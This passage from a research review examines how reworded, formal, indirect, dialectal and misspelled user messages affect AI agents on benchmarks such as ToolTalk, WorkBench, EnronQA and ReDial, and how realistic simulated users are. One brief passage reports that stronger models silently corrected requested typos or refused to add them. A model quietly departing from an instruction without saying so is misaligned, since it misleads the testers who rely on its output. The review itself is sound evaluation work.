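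Strict scoring alone can't explain the difference, because AgentRobustBench also compares most arguments literally and found that rewording lowered scores by only two points. The limits on the rewording may matter more. Zhou and colleagues told their model not to change places, names, numbers, dates and other specific entities, which are the words that usually end up in arguments. If the rewrites in the 2025 study changed such words, literal scoring may have rejected some correct calls.

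The email study by Chen and colleagues shows more clearly how much the scoring method matters. For WorkBench, its set of office tasks, they report how well the agent's tool calls match the expected ones and whether the final state of the data is correct. Casual wording lowered the match by 14.8 points, more than any other style, but lowered the share of completed tasks by only 0.4 points. The agent probably looked things up differently and still reached the right result. Scoring only the calls would have made casual wording look like the most harmful style.

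Some of the losses may still be real rather than artefacts. Formal wording lowered the match by 10.5 points and task completion by 12.2, and indirect wording lowered them by 8.4 and 10.7.

### Email requests in different styles and dialects

Chen and colleagues ran three tests with gpt-5.6-terra. In EnronQA, the model answers 400 questions, using five emails that a search program selects from a person's inbox for each one. ToolTalk has 50 conversations with about four user messages each. A conversation succeeds only if the agent makes every required tool call and takes no wrong action. In the 90 email tasks from WorkBench, the agent chooses from 26 tools.

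The next table shows the success rate (in percent) with the original requests and the change (in percentage points) with each altered version. An asterisk marks a p-value below 5%, not corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Version | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indirect | -3.2* | -22.4* | -10.7* |
| Formal | -1.0 | -13.9* | -12.2* |
| Casual | -1.0 | -4.0 | -0.4 |
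| Verbose | -3.0* | -4.7 | -1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | -8.7 | -8.5* |
| With learners' mistakes | -1.8 | -9.3* | -4.1 |
| Indian English | -3.9* | -14.7* | -1.9 |
| Singapore English | -2.6* | -8.7* | -7.0* |
| Black South African English | -2.7* | 0.0 | -0.7 |
| Nigerian English | -2.7* | -6.8 | -0.4 |

Indirect requests, which hint at what the user wants, are the only style that clearly lowered success on all three tests. The loss on ToolTalk looks much larger than the others partly because one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. On the 49 conversations with an indirect version, the success rate fell from 52.4% to 29.9%. If all messages were equally difficult and independent, this would mean that success per message fell from about 85% to 73%, which is close to the loss on WorkBench's single requests.

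ToolTalk also replays a stored conversation. Before each of the agent's replies, the test restores the history and the databases to what they would be if every earlier step had been correct. A mistake in one reply therefore can't affect the next, and a question from the agent gets no answer. The results don't include the errors that would build up in a live conversation or the repairs a user would make.

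The 10.7-point loss for indirect requests on WorkBench, about ten tasks, may be unreliable. Only 64 of the 90 tasks have an accepted hint, yet the detailed results of Chen and colleagues give a sample of 90. If the test included the other 26 hints, they could account for much of the loss, because many hints failed the checks after losing the detail that identified the email.

### Actions the agent leaves out

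On ToolTalk, gpt-5.6-terra failed mostly by leaving out required tool calls. The share of these calls that it made fell by 11.3 percentage points with indirect requests and 10.3 with formal ones. The rate of incorrect actions changed by three points or less, which could be chance.

On WorkBench, the agent made no tool call in 12.2% of tasks with formal requests, compared with 0.4% with the original ones. This increase is almost exactly the size of the loss. Unwanted changes to the data fell from 8.9% to 4.8% of tasks. With indirect requests, the agent made no tool call in only 1.5% of tasks, but its calls more often failed to produce the right result.

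Chen and colleagues think these requests cause trouble because they make the desired action less explicit. They checked how often the main verb of the original request was still the main verb of the rewritten one. On WorkBench, this was true of 4.7% of the indirect versions and 15.5% of the formal ones, compared with 26 to 31% of the plain rewrites. However, it was true of only 14.4% of the verbose versions, which did almost no harm, so a change of main verb can't be the whole explanation.

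The problem with formal requests may partly come from how the researchers generated them. Under the published instructions, the rewriting model's task is to rewrite a question about an email, and the suggested openings include "Could you please confirm" and "I wanted to check". If the model applied these to a command such as "Delete Carlos's last email", the result might read like a question. The judge that compared the meanings had to ignore politeness and directness, so it could have accepted the change. An agent that then asked whether to delete the email would be behaving sensibly, and a real user could answer yes.

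The results for other models support the finding on indirect requests more than the one on formal requests. On ToolTalk, indirect requests lowered gpt-5.4-mini's score by 19.7 points and Kimi-K2.6's by 14.3. Formal requests lowered gpt-5.4-mini's score by 16.7 points but Kimi-K2.6's by only 3.5, which could be chance. The researchers didn't run these two models on WorkBench.

### When the search fails first

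In EnronQA, altering a question can make the search program miss the email that the model needs. The verbose versions add chatter about the user's day to the question. With BM25, an older search program that matches words, the share of questions for which the right email was among the five results fell by 28 points, and gpt-5.6-terra's accuracy fell by 26. With SPLADE, a neural search program, the share hardly changed and accuracy fell by only 3 points. The table of results uses SPLADE, so it doesn't show how badly long messages can affect a simpler system.

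BM25 failed more often on questions with more padding. Chen and colleagues took the questions for which BM25 had originally found the right email and sorted them into quarters by how much longer the verbose version was. BM25 still found the email for 95.7% of questions in the quarter with the least padding, but only 44.6% in the quarter with the most.

Better search doesn't help with indirect requests or dialects in the same way. With SPLADE, indirect questions lowered accuracy by 3.2 points but lowered the share of emails found by only 1.8 points. The four dialects together lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and the share of emails found by 0.9 points. Some of the errors must therefore arise when the model reads the question and the emails.

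The researchers also examined 44 cases in which the right email was available and gpt-5.6-terra had answered the original question correctly but a restyled one incorrectly. Claude Opus 5 labelled the errors, and one of the researchers reviewed the labels. In 19 cases, the answer contained something the email didn't support. In four, the model gave the wrong kind of answer, such as a name instead of a time. Nine cases, about a fifth of the total, were marked wrong because the reference answer was defective or the grading was too strict.

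In 237 cases, the right email wasn't among the five search results. The model still answered confidently in 176 of them and reported that the information was missing in only 55. A failed search is easier to notice when a customer database returns nothing than when an email search returns five emails that look relevant.

### Dialect results and their limits

Each of the four dialects lowered accuracy on EnronQA by 2.6 to 3.9 points. The effects were not as consistent in the agent tests. Indian English lowered gpt-5.6-terra's score by 14.7 points on ToolTalk but only 1.9 on WorkBench. On ToolTalk, Black South African English lowered gpt-5.4-mini's score by 18.0 points but did not lower gpt-5.6-terra's. Kimi-K2.6's score fell by between 0.7 and 6.8 points in three of the dialects and rose by 2.7 in Nigerian English, but none of these four changes is statistically significant. The results don't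 support ranking the dialects by difficulty.

The samples are also small. With 50 conversations, the 95% interval for Indian English on ToolTalk is a loss of 4.7 to 25.3 points.

Chen and colleagues also made the dialect messages extreme by applying the Multi-VALUE rules at the maximum feature density, which they call a deliberate worst case. The masked values stayed unchanged, so corrupted names or times didn't cause the losses.

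Many of the p-values would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.12% for the 42 in the main results. The losses from indirect and formal requests on ToolTalk are clearly below this threshold, and Indian English on EnronQA, with a reported p-value of 0.1%, is borderline. All other results miss it, including every dialect result on the two agent tests. Bonferroni is strict, and indirect requests lowered success for all three models on both tests that all of them took, so the evidence for that effect is stronger than the individual p-values suggest. No similar pattern supports the dialect losses on the agent tests.

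### Requests with missing or false information

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, changed the information that an agent receives, which goes further than rewording it. They removed details, added irrelevant ones, or replaced details with false ones. Each change was to the user's message, the procedures to follow, the context from earlier work, or the tool descriptions. Another language model checked that each altered task kept its original goal and could still be solved.

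Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon contains long tasks across several software applications. Averaged over the models and all twelve combinations, scores fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Results for individual combinations are available for five models. Removing information from the user's message lowered scores on Toolathlon far more than any other change, while changes to the procedures lowered scores the most on APEX-Agents.

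In this test, a simulated user supplies missing information if the agent asks for it. The large loss on Toolathlon therefore suggests that agents often didn't ask, or didn't ask for the right thing, although the published averages don't show which.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding at the clean version. In 27, the agent never expressed any doubt about a value or a conclusion. In 13, it accepted a corrupted value and used it in its later reasoning and final output. Only one agent clearly stated that there was a problem, and it then gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source.

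These 30 runs cover changes to all four kinds of input, so they don't show how often a false detail in a user's message goes unnoticed. They also exclude every run in which the agent noticed a problem and recovered. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to the change.

Errors that cause no visible failure may be the most harmful. The success rate of another model, Hunyuan-3-High, fell by 21 points when the researchers gave it a false description of a tool, but by only five when they removed a tool entirely. Xu and colleagues point out that a falsely described tool still runs without an error message, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool. A mistyped order number that belongs to another order would probably be dangerous for the same reason. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because each group had only 19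 tasks and the tasks differed between groups.

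## Whether generated typing errors resemble real ones

Typo tests predict how an assistant will perform with real customers only if their errors resemble the ones customers make. A tester can compare generated and real errors by how often they occur, what kinds they are, where they fall (in common words or in names and numbers), and how they cluster by person, device and message.

A generated message can have about as many errors as real ones and still differ from them in other respects. The typo version of Nadia Brandt's message has errors in 20% of its words, all of them garbled letters in ordinary words. On her phone she might instead write "hi this is nadia brand i want to return the desk lamp from order W5038416 the switch is broken and nobodys answered my emails". A grammar checker that counts missing capitals and full stops could give both versions a similar score. But the only error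 in the second version likely to cause trouble is the surname, which her phone may have changed to "brand" by autocorrect.

### Error rates in real and simulated chats

Liu and colleagues built a framework called realsim to compare simulated users with real ones. It contains about 1,000 real English conversations from two public collections. In each conversation, a person works on a single task for at least four messages. A model summarises the task, and seven simulated users then attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Six are prompted models that play either "a human user" or a persona that fits the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The seventh, UserLM, is a model trained on real users' messages. A rule-based checker, LanguageTool, counts the errors.

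| Writer | Words per conversation | Error score | Distance from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.17 | |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.77 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 9.91 | 4.02 |
| GPT-5.2, fitted persona | 2,102 | 6.52 | 3.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 2.06 | 7.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fitted persona | 524 | 2.95 | 6.22 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 2.00 | 7.33 |
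| Gemma 3, fitted persona | 412 | 1.98 | 7.33 |

The last column gives the distance between the two distributions, which is the average amount by which the scores of individual conversations would have to change to turn the simulator's distribution into the real one. This distance is at least as large as the difference between the two averages, and can be much larger. GPT-5.2 with the generic persona is only 0.7 away from real users on average, but its distance is 4.0, so it must make too many errors in some conversations and too few in others. With a fitted persona, its average is further from that of real users but its distance is smaller, so a tester who compared only the averages would pick the wrong persona.

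GPT-4o-mini's distance equals the gap between the averages, so it makes too few errors across the whole range. Its instructions say that people make typos, punctuate imperfectly and find typing an effort, but also tell it not to overdo this.

The unit of the score is unclear, because Liu and colleagues label it a rate in one table and a number of errors in another. If it is errors per 100 words, real users make about 14 errors in a typical conversation. If it is errors per conversation, real users make about six per 100 words. GPT-5.2 with the generic persona would then make only 1.5 per 100 words, reaching a similar total because it writes more than four times as much. On this second reading, none of the prompted simulators comes close to real users' errors per 100 words.

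UserLM's typing errors come closest to real ones, but it had the advantage of training on data from WildChat, which also supplied some of the test conversations. Even though its errors are realistic, its vocabulary is far less varied than real users'.

Some of the errors LanguageTool reports aren't errors. A checker that relies on a dictionary can flag a correctly spelled drug or graphics card that it doesn't know, and it can miss a typo that forms another word, such as "now" for "not". Liu and colleagues compared several of their other labels with human judgements, but not the error counts. Across the 16 subject areas in realsim, the error scores of GPT-5.2 with the generic persona had a correlation of 0.73 with those of real users. False flags might explain part of this correlation, because both would mention the same drugs and graphics cards.

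### Missing full stops and misspelled words

Li, Liu and Huang (2025) also compared human and generated messages in *VicSim*, a simulator for training dispatchers who answer reports of thefts, noise and other incidents. They used chats from 2018 and 2019, written by people at universities and colleges, and had a classifier label each message with one of 36 types of error or with none. Only 4% of the human messages had no error, compared with over 88% of messages from models without the special training described below.

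The errors found in 96% of people's messages were not all misspellings. The most common was missing punctuation at the end, which many people leave out of chat messages on purpose. The classifier also labels sentence fragments and an unsuitable register as errors, though both are normal in a chat. In one example, a student's message about a noisy neighbour is a long sentence without a capital or a full stop, but every word is spelled correctly. The classifier was 94% accurate on its own validation data, but that data came from a general grammar collection and ordinary written sentences, so the classifier may well be less accurate on chats.

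To make their simulator more humanlike, Li and colleagues trained it against a second model whose task was to distinguish its messages from real ones. The simulator learned to make more errors, although more than 55% of its messages still had none. It mostly learned to drop the final full stop, because the second model relied on that clue. The second model identified the simulated message in a pair 88% of the time when the real one had a punctuation error, but only 25% of the time when the real one had no error. Training therefore did little to reward rarer errors such as misspellings.

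According to the paper, VicSim's mix of errors correlates more strongly with people's than GPT-4's does, but it reports correlations of 0.66 for VicSim and 0.88 for GPT-4. Either the two numbers are swapped or the claim is false.

Spelling may barely affect other measures of realism. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real messages on ten statistics, including message length, punctuation density and variety of vocabulary, with a score of 1 meaning that all ten match. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 0.51 when prompted to play a user and 0.86 after training on real users' messages. None of the statistics counts misspellings. Typos affect some of them indirectly, since a misspelled word looks like a rare new word, but a simulator could score very well without making any.

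### Errors that people leave in

Keystroke studies measure typing errors more directly, because the researchers know what each person meant to type. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal and colleagues had 168,000 volunteers copy sentences, mostly on physical keyboards. About 1.2% of the characters in the finished sentences were wrong. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (2019), Palin and colleagues ran a similar test with 37,000 volunteers on phones and found that 2.3% were wrong.

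These percentages are shares of characters, but typo tests usually set a share of words. If words have five letters and errors fall independently, 1.2% of characters corresponds to about 6% of words and 2.3% to about 11%. The real shares of words are probably lower, because one word can contain several errors. Customers writing their own messages may make more errors than the volunteers, who could see the correct spelling, because customers may not know how to spell a word and may care less about getting it right.

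People correct many of their typing errors before they send a message. Baba and Suzuki (2012) logged keystrokes to compare the errors that people fixed while typing with those that stayed in the text, and found that the two groups clearly differed in kind. A program that copies every typing error will therefore include some that rarely reach an assistant. MulTypo, the typo program for 12 languages by Zhao and colleagues, makes insertions less frequent based on Baba and Suzuki's study, and its other rules also come from research on typing.

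These findings describe typing on physical keyboards. Zhao and colleagues point out that touchscreens produce different errors and that autocorrection interferes with them. Autocorrection can fix a harmless typo such as "lanp", but it can also replace an unfamiliar surname with a common word. Phone users may therefore send fewer errors in ordinary words and relatively more in names, which are often protected values. The overall error rates in the copying studies can't show whether this happens. Most typo programs leave numbers unchanged, and some also protect names, so they couldn't reproduce such a pattern.

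How errors are distributed across users matters because accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the error rate. In HIVE, small models lost no accuracy until about 12% of the words contained an error. Suppose customers misspell 6% of their words on average. If everyone misspells 6%, a model like those in HIVE should lose no accuracy. But if three customers in ten misspell 20% and the others make no errors, those three are well past the point where accuracy starts to fall. MulTypo gives every message the same share of errors and spreads them over different words, so it simulates only the case where everyone makes errors at the same rate.

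### Asking people whether typos look natural

Zhao and colleagues also had at least 15 participants in each language mark 30 sentences with typos as natural or unnatural. MulTypo had altered half of the sentences, and a program that ignores keyboard layout had altered the rest. In English, participants judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other program's. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages, though the gap was sometimes small (6.1 to 5.1 in Tamil). In Arabic, the other program scored slightly higher (6.6 to 6.0).

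The study shows that basing typos on keyboard layout makes them look more plausible, but it can't show that they look real. The participants never saw real typos, so nobody knows how many sentences with genuine errors they would have called natural. This is harder to guess because two thirds of the sentences had typos at a rate of 40% or 70%, which few people would ever send, and participants found sentences less natural the more typos they contained.

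The instructions also favoured MulTypo, which uses key adjacency to generate typos, unlike its competitor. They described natural typos as mistakes that people might realistically make on a physical keyboard, and gave errors involving adjacent keys as an example.

People aren't necessarily good judges of whether generated text resembles real writing. In the VicSim study, raters scored one invented answer, a confident description of a small metal pipe, as more human-like than the vaguer answer a real person had written.

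Zhao and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B on five tasks at three typo rates, using both MulTypo's generated errors and real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The model scored higher with the generated errors in 13 of the 15 combinations. At a typo rate of 10%, the difference was negligible in arithmetic (53.8% with generated errors and 53.3% with real ones) but larger on exam questions (43.4% and 37.8%).

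MulTypo may therefore understate the harm that real errors do. Zhao and colleagues say its effect generally falls between those of the simpler program and the Wikipedia errors, but in most of these comparisons it did less harm than either. The Wikipedia errors aren't an ideal standard, however, because some of the edits change a word's meaning, and errors that survive in an encyclopedia until someone fixes them may differ from those in a hurried message to a shop.

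### What happens when testers ask a model for typos

Prompting a model to add typos is easier than writing a program to do it, but the model may not follow the instruction. In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues used gpt-5-mini for most of the rewriting but the older gpt-4o-mini for typos, because stronger models tended to correct the typos or refuse to add them. Silent corrections are worse than refusals for a tester, who then counts a clean message as a misspelled one and overestimates the agent's robustness.

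The realsim results suggest that the difficulty depends on what the tester asks for. GPT-4o-mini added errors to a given text in AgentRobustBench but made few when it played a user. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, had an average error score close to that of real users when it played the same role. It may be less likely to add errors to someone else's sentence than to write carelessly in character. But many of the errors in its score could be missing capitals or punctuation, so the result doesn't prove that it misspells words as often as people do.

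Even when a model makes typing errors as instructed, the test designer has to choose the error rate. Suh and colleagues instruct their simulated careless typist to make an error in roughly one word in five. The next table compares this rate with others in the report's tests and with the estimates from the copying studies.

| Where the rate comes from | Share of words with an error |
|---|---|
| People copying text on physical keyboards (estimate) | about 6% |
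| MulTypo's lowest dose | 10% |
| People copying text on phones (estimate) | about 11% |
| Dose at which accuracy began to fall in HIVE | about 12% |
| Careless typist of Suh and colleagues | about 20% |
| Default typo program in Brittlebench | 50% |

An error rate of one word in five is nearly twice the estimated rate for phones and more than three times the estimate for keyboards. It is also above the rate at which small models began to lose accuracy, so the choice of rate alone could make harmless noise harmful. The rate could describe one careless person, and Suh and colleagues use it for only one persona in a larger pool. But they draw personas at random, and the share of careless typists in the pool isn't based on their share among real users.

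### When unrealistic errors are still useful

A tester who wants to find faults doesn't need to match the real rate of typing errors. If one swapped letter makes an agent return the wrong item, the fault is worth fixing even if only one customer in 10,000 would trigger it, and testing with a high error rate will reveal it sooner. An agent that copes with errors in half of a customer's words will probably also cope with errors in 6% of them. These arguments hold only if the test includes the kinds of error that customers make. For example, a program that never misspells surnames can't show, at any error rate, that misspelled surnames are harmless.

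For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified common problems in real users' messages, such as vague or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details and changes of topic. Typos were not among them. A model adds these problems to the simulated user's messages, and the researchers adjust that model's instructions to lower a strong reference agent's success rate as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 72%. Although the kinds of problem are realistic, their severity was tuned to make an agent fail, so the nine-point drop doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary customers' messages.

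A company deciding whether to spend money on handling typos needs to estimate how much harm they do, and that requires realistic errors. Comparing two agents also requires realistic errors. In one of HIVE's experiments, replaced letters did about ten times as much damage as transposed or doubled ones, so an agent that handles transpositions well could win or lose a comparison depending on the mix of errors.

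The study by Suh and colleagues offers some broader evidence for imitating real users. They trained assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the assistants. The one trained with a role-playing model won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained version, which is no clear improvement, while the one trained with a simulator that was itself trained on real users' messages won 58%. These simulators differ in much more than spelling, and the study examined training rather than testing. On a separate benchmark, the realistic simulator helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding, where answers are usually right or wrong. Returning a lamp is probably more like the maths problems in this respect.

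The two purposes call for separate tests. For the realistic test, a company with chat logs could use its own customers' errors. For each simulated conversation, a program would pick a real customer from the logs and copy the number, kinds and positions of that person's errors into the simulated messages, handling phone and computer messages separately. This would preserve the differences between careful and careless typists, which a single average error rate removes. Finding the errors in the logs is hard, because a checker such as LanguageTool makes mistakes and only the customer knows whether "Brand" should have been "Brandt". Order records would settle many of those cases, because they contain the name the customer gave when ordering.

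## Whether simulated dialect speakers stand in for real ones

Customers' typing errors are fairly simple to imitate because most affect a single word. A dialect affects grammar, vocabulary and phrasing throughout a message, so testers usually have a program or model generate it. They then need to know whether the generated messages can replace those from real speakers.

Speakers of the dialect can judge whether the simulated text reads like something they would write, which tests its authenticity. Testers can also run the same agent with simulated and real speakers and compare its success rates, which tests how well the simulation predicts results with real speakers. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) calls these properties "fidelity" and "outcome calibration."

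Dialect speakers can accept simulated messages that poorly predict how an agent will perform with real customers. Suppose a simulated customer writes flawless African American English but always gives her order number in the first message, while real customers often forget it. Speakers would approve of every sentence, but the test would overestimate the agent's success. Errors that speakers reject can also have little effect on a score. Speakers rejected about a third of Multi-VALUE's Indian English questions, yet correcting them raised RoBERTa's score by only 1.6 points.

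### African American English and Bavarian written by models

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared imitation interviews and tweets written by three models with 272 real interviews of African American English speakers and about 110,000 real tweets by people who probably use the dialect. A program counted seven grammatical features in all the texts. The table shows four of them per 10,000 sentences, with interviews before the slash and tweets after it.

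| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be" for habits ("He be doing too much") | 30 / 44 | 5 / 36 | 14 / 4 | 11 / 88 |
| Double negatives | 515 / 250 | 188 / 72 | 231 / 267 | 23 / 205 |
| "Ain't" | 85 / 242 | 254 / 202 | 159 / 881 | 0.7 / 116 |
| "Done" for completed actions ("I done lost my wallet") | 11 / 14 | 4 / 13 | 2 / 66 | 0.1 / 3 |

None of the models comes close to people on all four features. Llama used "ain't" in its tweets more than three times as often as people did, while GPT-4o-mini almost never used it in interviews. One reason may be that the published interview instructions describe the speaker as an African American man or woman from a certain city but don't call for the dialect, whereas the tweet instructions do. A simulated user given only a demographic persona may therefore write mostly standard English.

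Some of the counts are unreliable. The program that detects a dropped "is" was 96% accurate, but people drop it in only about 3% of their sentences, so its mistakes could outnumber the real cases. The human rate of "ain't" in the interviews is also doubtful. In the main comparison it is a sixth of the rate of double negatives, but in the researchers' check on samples of the same interviews the two are almost equally common, so Gemma and Llama may not overuse "ain't" in interviews.

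The models also changed what the speakers talked about. Their invented interviewees often came from poor and violent neighbourhoods, had absent fathers, and saw basketball or the army as a way out. If a simulated customer explains her return with a story like this, the tester has changed the content of her message as well as her dialect.

Other studies that asked people to judge simulated dialect got better results. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans generally rated texts continued by three models at least as highly as the human originals, including on whether they sounded like something a Black American might say. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers rated the realism of sentences converted into dialect by two model-based methods at 7.97 and 7.62 out of 10.

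These ratings are compatible with the counts, because a reader can find each sentence plausible without noticing that a feature appears too often across thousands of sentences. Raters may even prefer exaggerated dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, raters tended to disagree that the real tweets contained features of African American English, but agreed that GPT's did.

Bavarian seems harder for models. For *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (Winkler, Blaschke and Plank, 2026), 76 dialect speakers rated ten short answers from 0 to 3, nine written by GPT-4o-mini and one translated by a person. The model's answers averaged 1.1 for containing dialect and 1.4 for authenticity, while the human translation got 2.5 and 1.8.

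People had to say whether they would use the sentence themselves, a strict test on which even the human answer scored 1.8. Bavarian varies by region, and people from the translator's own region rated the human answer higher. There was only one human answer, and the researchers picked the other nine to illustrate different faults, so the averages don't describe typical output. In a separate reading of 100 generated question-answer pairs, 70% of the questions and 6% of the answers were in standard German.

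One of the faults would matter when testing an agent. Asked whether the beer is cold, GPT-4o-mini wrote "Es steht's im Kühlschrank". The intended meaning was presumably that the beer is in the fridge, but in Bavarian the sentence means "you are in the fridge", addressed to several people. If an agent misunderstood such a message, that wouldn't show that the agent can't understand Bavarian.

### Rules and speakers' own wording

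Ziems and colleagues say that Multi-VALUE's transformations predict performance on text translated by people, but that text started as the program's output. Speakers of Chicano and Indian English read the questions the program had changed, and reworded or removed the changes they found ungrammatical.

For Chicano English, the close agreement means little because there was hardly any loss to predict. The program had changed only 21.6% of the questions, and RoBERTa scored 81.8 in standard English, 81.5 on the rule-made version and 81.6 on the corrected one. Indian English is a better test. BERT lost 6.4 points on the rule-made questions and 4.9 on the corrected ones. When the researchers compared versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on different dialect texts, both sets of questions ranked them in the same order. The rules therefore overstate the loss somewhat but can show which of several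 models handles the dialect better.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests that chatbot auditors use Multi-VALUE and points out that speakers checked its grammar. That check helps establish whether the simulated dialect is authentic, but it can't show that a chatbot would do as badly with real speakers as with simulated ones.

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues built a test set called ReDial. They had 13 speakers of African American English rewrite 1,216 prompts from seven tests of programming, maths, logic and planning. The speakers could change words and add fillers but had to keep names, numbers and program code. One rewritten programming task includes "Aight, Listen. Say you got a list of numbers yeah?" A second speaker checked that each rewrite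 sounded natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that it kept the essential information.

Across 13 models, all now old, average success fell from 59.7% on the original prompts to 52.9% on the speakers' rewrites. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6% and the reasoning model o1 from 89.2% to 86.6%. The researchers then applied Multi-VALUE's rules to the same prompts and tested five of the models. More dialect features generally meant lower success, but even at the highest density the losses were mostly much smaller than with the speakers' rewrites. Only the small model Phi-3-Mini did worse with the rules than with the rewrites.

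Lin and colleagues conclude that rules miss the conversational norms of the dialect. For example, speakers wrote "wrap it up" where the original said "encode the answer", a change that no grammar rule makes. GPT-4o's performance tended to drop more on prompts that contained more of the expressions that best distinguish the rewrites from the originals (a correlation of -0.32). For 12 features taken from the literature on the dialect, the correlation was -0.26. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them is only slight evidence that conversational norms matter.

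GPT-4o's drop in performance is also a problem for this explanation. About four fifths of the drop comes from the planning problems, which make up a fifth of the test. Success on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the prompt also told GPT-4o to think step by step, it solved 66.2% of these problems in African American English. It could evidently interpret many of them, so the dialect may have affected how it worked through the problems more than how well it interpreted them.

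The speakers also reworded the instructions on how to present the answer. In one programming task, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement rather than an instruction to use that name. A function with the wrong name fails the automatic check even if it works.

At least one rewrite seems to have changed the problem. It says that a seller sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and then that he sold 15 more on Sunday. Taken literally, these statements contradict each other, but Lin and colleagues count GPT-4o's confusion over the two numbers as a reasoning error.

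Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. Ziems and colleagues measured how much the score changes when speakers correct the program's mistakes, which leaves most of the program's grammar and vocabulary in place. Lin and colleagues measured how much more performance drops when speakers rewrite freely than when a program applies only grammar rules. The studies also used different tests and models, and Ziems and colleagues made their comparison only for Chicano and Indian English.

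ReDial is closer to what a tester needs, because real customers don't limit themselves to a list of grammatical features. But its speakers edited a standard English text already in the answer box, under instructions to reflect the features of their dialect, and may have used more of those features than they would when writing to a shop.

Rules can also produce too little dialect. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026), rules derived from Korean conversations could be applied in model-written prose at only 22 to 62% of the rate in real speech. Applying every rule wherever possible didn't close the gap, because the list of dialect markers was too short. Simulated users also write tidy prose, so applying such rules to their messages could leave testers with too little dialect.

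### Real customers on 18 shop tasks

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in whole conversations. They ran each τ-bench shop task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user, grouped the tasks by success rate, and picked three from each of the six levels, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's average success rate with simulated users on these 18 tasks was 50% by design.

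Next, people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer with the same GPT-4o agent. Each person did two harder and two easier tasks, writing their own messages from a written scenario. Each group in the table had about 40 people, except the oldest group of African American English speakers, which had 22. Calibration error, explained below, measures how far results with simulated users are from results with people.

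| Group | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| African American English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| African American English, 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| African American English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
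| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The difference remained significant (p < 0.001) after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant, but with about 160 conversations per country, the study could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points.

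The calibration error compares success separately at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with people at level i − success with simulated users at level i|

Here wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at level i. An invented example with three equally common levels shows why the average success rate isn't enough.

| Level | With simulated users | With people | Difference |
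|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Easy | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Average | 53.3% | 53.3% | 20 |

The two averages are identical, but the calibration error is 20 points because the differences don't cancel out in the formula. Similarly, the agent's average success with speakers of standard American English was almost the same as its 50% with simulated users, yet the calibration error was 11.7. For speakers of African American English, the calibration error was 20.3.

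Even a perfect simulator would score above zero on this measure. With about 80 conversations per level, as in the full group of standard English speakers, chance alone would add about four points. The choice of tasks adds more, because an agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% level. This may partly explain why Americans succeeded in 30.8% of their attempts at the "impossible" tasks. Seshadri and colleagues don't report the calibration error for a second batch of identical simulated users, which would have shown how much of the 11.7 is noise.

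Neither problem explains the difference between the two dialect groups, since both did the same tasks. But the calibration error can't be much smaller than the difference between the averages, which is 10.6 points for speakers of African American English. Their higher calibration error therefore partly reflects their lower success rate.

### What could explain the gap

The 11.2-point gap between the two American groups may not come from how they wrote. Seshadri and colleagues asked people which English they mostly use every day, and kept only White participants who chose standard American English and Black participants who chose African American English. Dialect and race coincide in this sample, so adjusting for education or age can't separate them. The groups may also have differed in income, time pressure, or how carefully they read the scenarios, which were in standard English.

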